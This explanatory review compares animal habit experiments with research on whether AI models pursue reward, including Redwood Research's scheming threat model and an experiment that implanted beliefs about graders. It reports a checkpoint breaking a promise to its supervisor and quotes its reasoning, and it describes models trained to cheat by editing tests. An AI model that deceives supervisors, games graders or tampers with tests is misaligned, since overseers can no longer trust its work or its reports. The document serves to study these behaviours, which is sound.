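Mallen and Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argue that very different motives can lead to equal success in training. They consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. A reward-seeker tries to do well on both because it wants the reward. A schemer does the same because it has some long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and needs high scores to gain influence after its release. A third agent has narrower drives, such as liking to pass tests and to please the scoring model, and never thinks about reward. If each agent is competent, and the narrower drives have the right strengths, all three earn the maximum reward.

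An agent that wants only what its developers intended may receive less reward than any of the others, because flawed tests sometimes reward cheating. The agents would also act differently after training. A schemer might try to gain power when it had a good opportunity, while an agent with a mixture of drives might behave much as it did during training. In principle, developers could test for some of these differences by credibly offering high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, even if that led the developers to retrain it, while an agent that cared about getting released would have a reason to refuse.

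Motives that earn equal scores aren't necessarily equally likely. Mallen and Shlegeris think simpler motives might have an advantage, and so might motives that need less thinking. They also note that many possible long-term aims would turn an agent into a schemer. Current models often fall short of the maximum score because they stay close to what they learned from text. Mallen has since stressed that the theory leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter most.

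The devaluation experiments rest on the same reasoning, since habitual and goal-directed rats both press a lever that delivers food. But a rat doesn't know it is being tested, whereas a scheming AI that recognised a test could give whatever answer would get it deployed.

### What in AI training corresponds to the food

Suppose developers train a coding agent by testing its programs and scoring it on how many tests they pass. The agent may be repeating methods that worked in training out of habit, it may want to give people programs they can use, or it may want a high score. All three explanations predict the same behaviour as long as useful programs earn high scores. The table gives their predictions for cases where the developers change one or both of these results after training.

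| What the agent learns after training | Repeats trained methods | Wants working code | Wants a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the program, and it will earn no score | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| Nobody needs the program, but it will still earn a score | Carries on | Stops | Carries on |
| People need the program, but it will earn no score | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |

The rat test resembles the first row. Illness made the pellets repellent, and presumably also removed whatever reinforcement signal they used to produce in the rat's brain. A rat that wanted sucrose would press less, but so would a rat that wanted the signal, because the pellets no longer supplied it. The lightly trained rats did press less, which showed that they weren't acting purely from habit, but the experiment couldn't separate these two desires. Psychologists assume that the rat wants the sucrose,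 since a rat is unlikely to have any idea of a signal in its brain, whereas a language model does have an idea of a score.

To tell whether an agent wants working code or a high score, a tester needs a case in which the agent can have one without the other, like Turner's choice between pizza and reward. One such case is not enough, because an agent that carries on after the score disappears may want working code or may be acting from habit. The tester therefore needs both of the last two rows.

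Even the first row matches the rat procedure only loosely. Cancelling the score changes what the work produces (the contingency), but not the agent's desire for a score. An illness can make a rat dislike sucrose, but there is no equally simple way to make a model dislike high scores.

People use "reward" both for the pellet and for the signal that drives learning, which adds to the confusion. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the signal that updates an agent from what the agent is trying to get, and proposes that the signal serves as evidence about how much of it the agent is getting. On that view, a learning signal can shape an agent's desire without being what the agent desires.

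### How a trained model differs from a rat

In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives its reward from outside. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin points out that animals must work out how rewarding something is from what they perceive, and then generate the reward signal themselves. He asks which human values an AI should learn to promote, and whether the human reward function would be a good choice. He does not address what trained AI systems come to want. His poster on the subject cites a review of goals and habits by Raymond Dolan and Peter Dayan, but nothing by Dickinson. Butlin played a small part in the debate over Dickinson's work by introducing Byrnes to the research on incentive learning.

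A released AI system usually receives no reward. As Butlin (2022) notes in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, engineers sometimes train a system until it performs well enough and then run it with a fixed policy. A coding agent, for example, receives a request and some files, but it receives no score when it finishes. Even in training, the score normally goes to the learning algorithm and not into the text the model receives. The agent could still pursue a high score, but it would have to act on its beliefs about how a grader would judge the work. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a reward-seeker might behave after release as if it could still be in training.

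A rat's pressing fades during an extinction test. A model with fixed weights won't unlearn a method this way, but it can react to results that appear in its input. A tester can also tell a language model that an outcome has lost its value, whereas Dickinson had to let his rats taste the food. Telling is quicker, but the model may not believe the tester, and would then carry on for reasons unrelated to habit. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) argue in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* that planning can produce the same persistence in other ways.

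The training method also doesn't show that a system acts from habit. REINFORCE and PPO are model-free only in how they compute their updates, and the networks they train may still learn to plan. Byrnes notes that whether model-free training produces planning depends on the details of the network.

### Whether more training favours habits

Adams's rats lost their sensitivity to the pellets' value as they practised one action for one food. Rats that work for two foods on two levers tend to remain goal-directed, even though their task is only slightly more varied. Developers train language models on many kinds of task, so heavily trained AI systems might not come to act from habit as Adams's rats did.

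Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training on a variety of tasks may favour general aims. Suppose an agent trains on 100 kinds of task and succeeds 50 times at each. If a trick works on only one kind of task, training can strengthen it at most 50 times. Training could strengthen the practice of working out what the grader will reward up to 5,000 times, if what the agent learns on one kind of task carries over to the others. This practice would also help with new tasks for which the agent has no trick. However, the same calculation applies to working out what the user wants, as long as the grader usually rewards doing what the user wants. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but adds that a desire for reward is only one of the motives that would lead to the same decisions. The variety of tasks is therefore a better argument against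 narrow habits than for reward-seeking.

Disuse might also matter. Redwood Research points out that a schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning to stop pursuing reward when doing so no longer serves its long-term aim. If training never uses that reasoning, the schemer may lose it and become a plain reward-seeker. The same argument can also apply to reward-seekers. An agent that always succeeds at a familiar task with the same method doesn't need to think about the score, and if it stops thinking about the score, it acts from habit.

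Greater capability could make a system more or less likely to pursue reward. Herd expects better planners to estimate reward more accurately and so to pursue it more consistently. Turner expects a better planner that already cares about something else to avoid pursuing reward, because it would see that doing so would change its aims. If Turner is right, what an agent comes to want early in training could matter more than its later capability.

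## Tests that change what an AI model believes is rewarded

A tester can test whether a coding agent is pursuing a high score or working code by convincing it that its grader rewards something different from what its developers want. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about their graders and then checked whether the models followed the graders or the developers. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

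### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to tell a model about a grader is to describe the grader in the prompt, and sometimes this works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the project, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models often suspect a trick. When a prompt stated a conflict between a grader and a user, GPT-5.5 thought it was a test and wrote its code in the user's style.

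The researchers therefore put the information into the model's training instead, using a technique called synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 news articles, style guides, meeting transcripts and other documents that treated the claim as true. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, much as it first learned from ordinary text. The documents described what graders or people prefer, but never how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

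Teaching a model a single new belief about what is rewarded turned out not to be enough to identify its motive. A model that learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to longer for-loops might switch to comprehensions to please the grader, or because it has concluded that users like them too. In a similar case from early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

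The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each one writes comprehensions. If *R* is that rate, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers comprehensions}) - R(\text{grader prefers loops})$$

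where the leadership always prefers the opposite. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons the researchers used log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), in place of the plain rates, because a rate that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They repeated this with two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They also replaced the leadership with users, or with a fictional EU law, which they expected models to care about least.

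To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party each time. It did less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the test still gave mixed results in the one case where the right answer went against the model's existing leaning.

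### What happened as training went on

The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a capabilities-only training run for OpenAI's o3, with no safety training, so they differ from the public o3. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the early one did, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. The gap changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

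The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish its work, but its supervisor grants access only if the model promises never to use the tool. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
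|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds that the model broke its promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by almost 70 in the late one. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and planned to break its promise: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." In a second task, where the model could falsify a compliance report, changing the belief also made a small difference early in training and a large one later.

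Before it learned from the documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the striking change is the drop to 9% in the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. If breaking the promise had been a habit, that copy should have continued to break it. If the model had been following the leadership, it should have kept its promise in the other condition, where the leadership demanded honesty.

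Redwood Research supplied two further models, which it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks, though the other two style choices showed the same trend. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a general tendency to satisfy graders, since the documents never mentioned editing tests. This seems right for gpt-oss-120b, because a model that had learned only to edit tests would have no reason to change its coding style to suit the grader.

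### How this differs from making food repellent

The two copies serve the same purpose as Adams and Dickinson's control rats, which also fell ill but learned to dislike a different food. Both copies read about a grader and a rival in documents of similar length and tone, so reading about graders cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

Illness changed what the pellets were worth to the rats, whereas the AI study changes the contingency, meaning which action earns the grader's approval, without changing what that approval is worth. The study shows that the late checkpoint used its beliefs about what its actions would earn. It doesn't test whether the behaviour depends on how much the model wants approval at that moment.

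The model could still be acting from a more general habit. Training might have taught it to work out what a grader likes and do that whenever a task looks like a coding test, whether or not anything the model wants depends on the result. Such a model would act on each new belief about the grader, as the late checkpoint did.

A true devaluation would leave those beliefs in place and make approval worthless. Both copies could learn that the grader gives high scores for comprehensions and that the leadership prefers loops. One copy would also learn that OpenAI deletes this grader's scores before anyone sees them or uses them for training, while the other would learn the same about an unrelated grader. If the first copy wrote fewer comprehensions than the second, its behaviour must have depended on what the score was worth. If they wrote equally many, the model might be acting from habit, might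 want high scores for their own sake, or might not believe that OpenAI deletes them.

With more training, Adams's rats became less sensitive to the value of the food, whereas the o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, but it counts against the idea that more reward training simply turns an AI system's behaviour into habit. It doesn't contradict the rat results, since language models train on far more varied tasks than Adams's rats did. Rats in one study also ignored devaluation at first and became sensitive to it later, so the o3 run may not have reached the stage at which behaviour becomes habitual, if there is one.

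### Approval as an end or as a means

Højmark and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might pursue approval. A terminal reward-seeker treats reward or approval as an end in itself, while an instrumental reward-seeker pursues approval because it helps with something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The schemer that Mallen and Shlegeris describe is an instrumental reward-seeker.

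The test cannot distinguish instrumental from terminal reward-seekers, since both do what they believe the grader rewards. The difference would matter when graders lose their power. An instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to please a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about, while a terminal one might keep seeking approval, and its behavior with no grader present is hard to predict.

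The devaluation test described above could help distinguish instrumental from terminal reward-seekers, because deleted scores are useless to an instrumental reward-seeker but might still appeal to a terminal one. A model's reasoning may also give clues. Apollo Research reported in an October 2026 follow-up paper that a model called GLM-5.3 sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. An instrumental reward-seeker would need to reason this way, though a model could do so without being one.

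### Whether models see through the implanted beliefs

A capable model might notice something odd about new beliefs such as its certainty that OpenAI's leadership has firm views on quotation marks. If it guessed why it had this belief, it could behave as it thought the researchers wanted, which is the problem the documents were meant to avoid.

The researchers looked for signs of this in about 80,000 samples of the models' reasoning and answers. Other language models flagged suspicious passages, and the researchers read the ones with the highest scores. They found one case, in which a cheating model's output raised the possibility that its information about grading was a "red herring". The search could only find doubts that a model had put into words, and the researchers accept that more capable models may detect the method.

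Disbelief could explain the main result, the growing gap, only if the later checkpoints had come to doubt the claims about users and leadership more than those about the grader. If they had doubted all the documents more, the gap should have shrunk. When the researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were, the late one gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about every party. This is weak evidence, as the researchers say, because a model may rate a document it is reading differently from a belief it has already absorbed.

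A more serious problem is that a model that writes what the grader prefers may have failed to recall the leadership's preference rather than overridden it. The checkpoints could usually state each party's preferences when asked directly, but while coding they almost never mentioned any except the grader's. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often than the early one did, which could explain part of the growing gap. The gap still grew when the researchers repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. But this left very few samples from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of the ten task sets added to the original four.

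Asking the model what each party prefers serves the same purpose as the reacquisition test in the rat experiments, but it is a weaker check because a model can answer correctly when asked and still not recall the fact during a task.

### Behaviour that looks more like habit

Other experiments have found AI systems continuing behaviour that no longer serves their assigned goal. Højmark and colleagues recall an early example from 2022, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. It was able to move through the level, so it did this either from habit or because it had acquired a different goal.

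Language models can also keep pursuing an old goal within a single conversation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent was assigned the goal of reducing the emissions of the companies in the fund, but first had to maximise profit for a while. Once the fund met a set target, the agent was supposed to return to cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks.

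The longer the agents had pursued profit, the further they strayed from the assigned goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini strayed substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell a few stocks it already held. Failing to sell was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and the agents mostly stayed close to their goal. When the researchers instead replaced only the agents' own past messages with random text, the agents strayed more as the number of these messages grew. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

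Copying one's own past behaviour resembles habit, but here it came from the text in the agent's context, without reward strengthening it or the model's weights changing. Copying was also only part of the explanation. When asked at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini in most runs named one that conflicted with the assigned goal, so it seems to have lost track of that goal or adopted another.

Newer models do better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept almost perfectly to their assigned goal for 30 rounds despite messages urging them to pursue another. But many of them drifted from the goal when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Some bought the right stocks with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. These models could usually identify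 the correct goal, which suggests that they had trouble carrying it out rather than that they had a different goal. Unclear instructions also contributed, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the prompt stated that the whole budget included existing holdings.

One of their experiments comes closer to showing habit. After each model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, the researchers edited its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched, much as people tended to press old keys only when rushed. However, the models that kept pursuing profit may have missed the edit or decided that the earlier conversation mattered more.

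Habit is also hard to separate from lack of ability in simple navigation tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small OpenAI model to find its way through a grid. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the route. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Removing the door resembles devaluation because it makes the key useless, but nobody had trained the model to collect keys in these grids, so its behaviour probably came from what it had learned about keys elsewhere. The model also made more mistakes on harder grids, and Arghal and colleagues warn that failures may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

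The result that looks most like Thorndike's law of effect comes from training only on honest answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) had GPT-4o mini solve coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing code meant only to pass the tests. They discarded every solution that cheated, leaving 146 honest ones. They then removed the prompt's encouragement to cheat and trained models on the honest solutions and the reasoning that led to them.

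GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated a lot before it, cheated less. But every model cheated more than a copy trained on the same kind of data with the encouraging prompt left in. The filter might have missed a few cheating solutions. Azarbal searched many of the samples by hand and removed two or three. Azarbal had also seen the same effect in a multiple-choice version, where no one needed to judge whether an answer was a cheat.

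The reasoning in the training examples probably caused the cheating. Half of the honest solutions included reasoning that mentioned a test, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. Turner sees this as support for his view that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and one reader said the models had learned to cheat "as a reflex". Another reader pointed out that Turner originally claimed that reward strengthens the hidden computations behind an answer, which is different from strengthening written reasoning. The models were also trained to imitate examples, without any reward. Training on the answers without the reasoning would show how much the reasoning matters.

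Lack of ability doesn't explain the cheating, because the examples showed the models how to solve the problems honestly. The models may have acquired a habit of thinking about tests, which led them to cheat, or they may have acquired the goal of passing them. A devaluation test could help distinguish these explanations. If the models learned that nobody would run the tests, cheating out of habit should continue, but a model that had cheated to pass the tests would have no reason to cheat.
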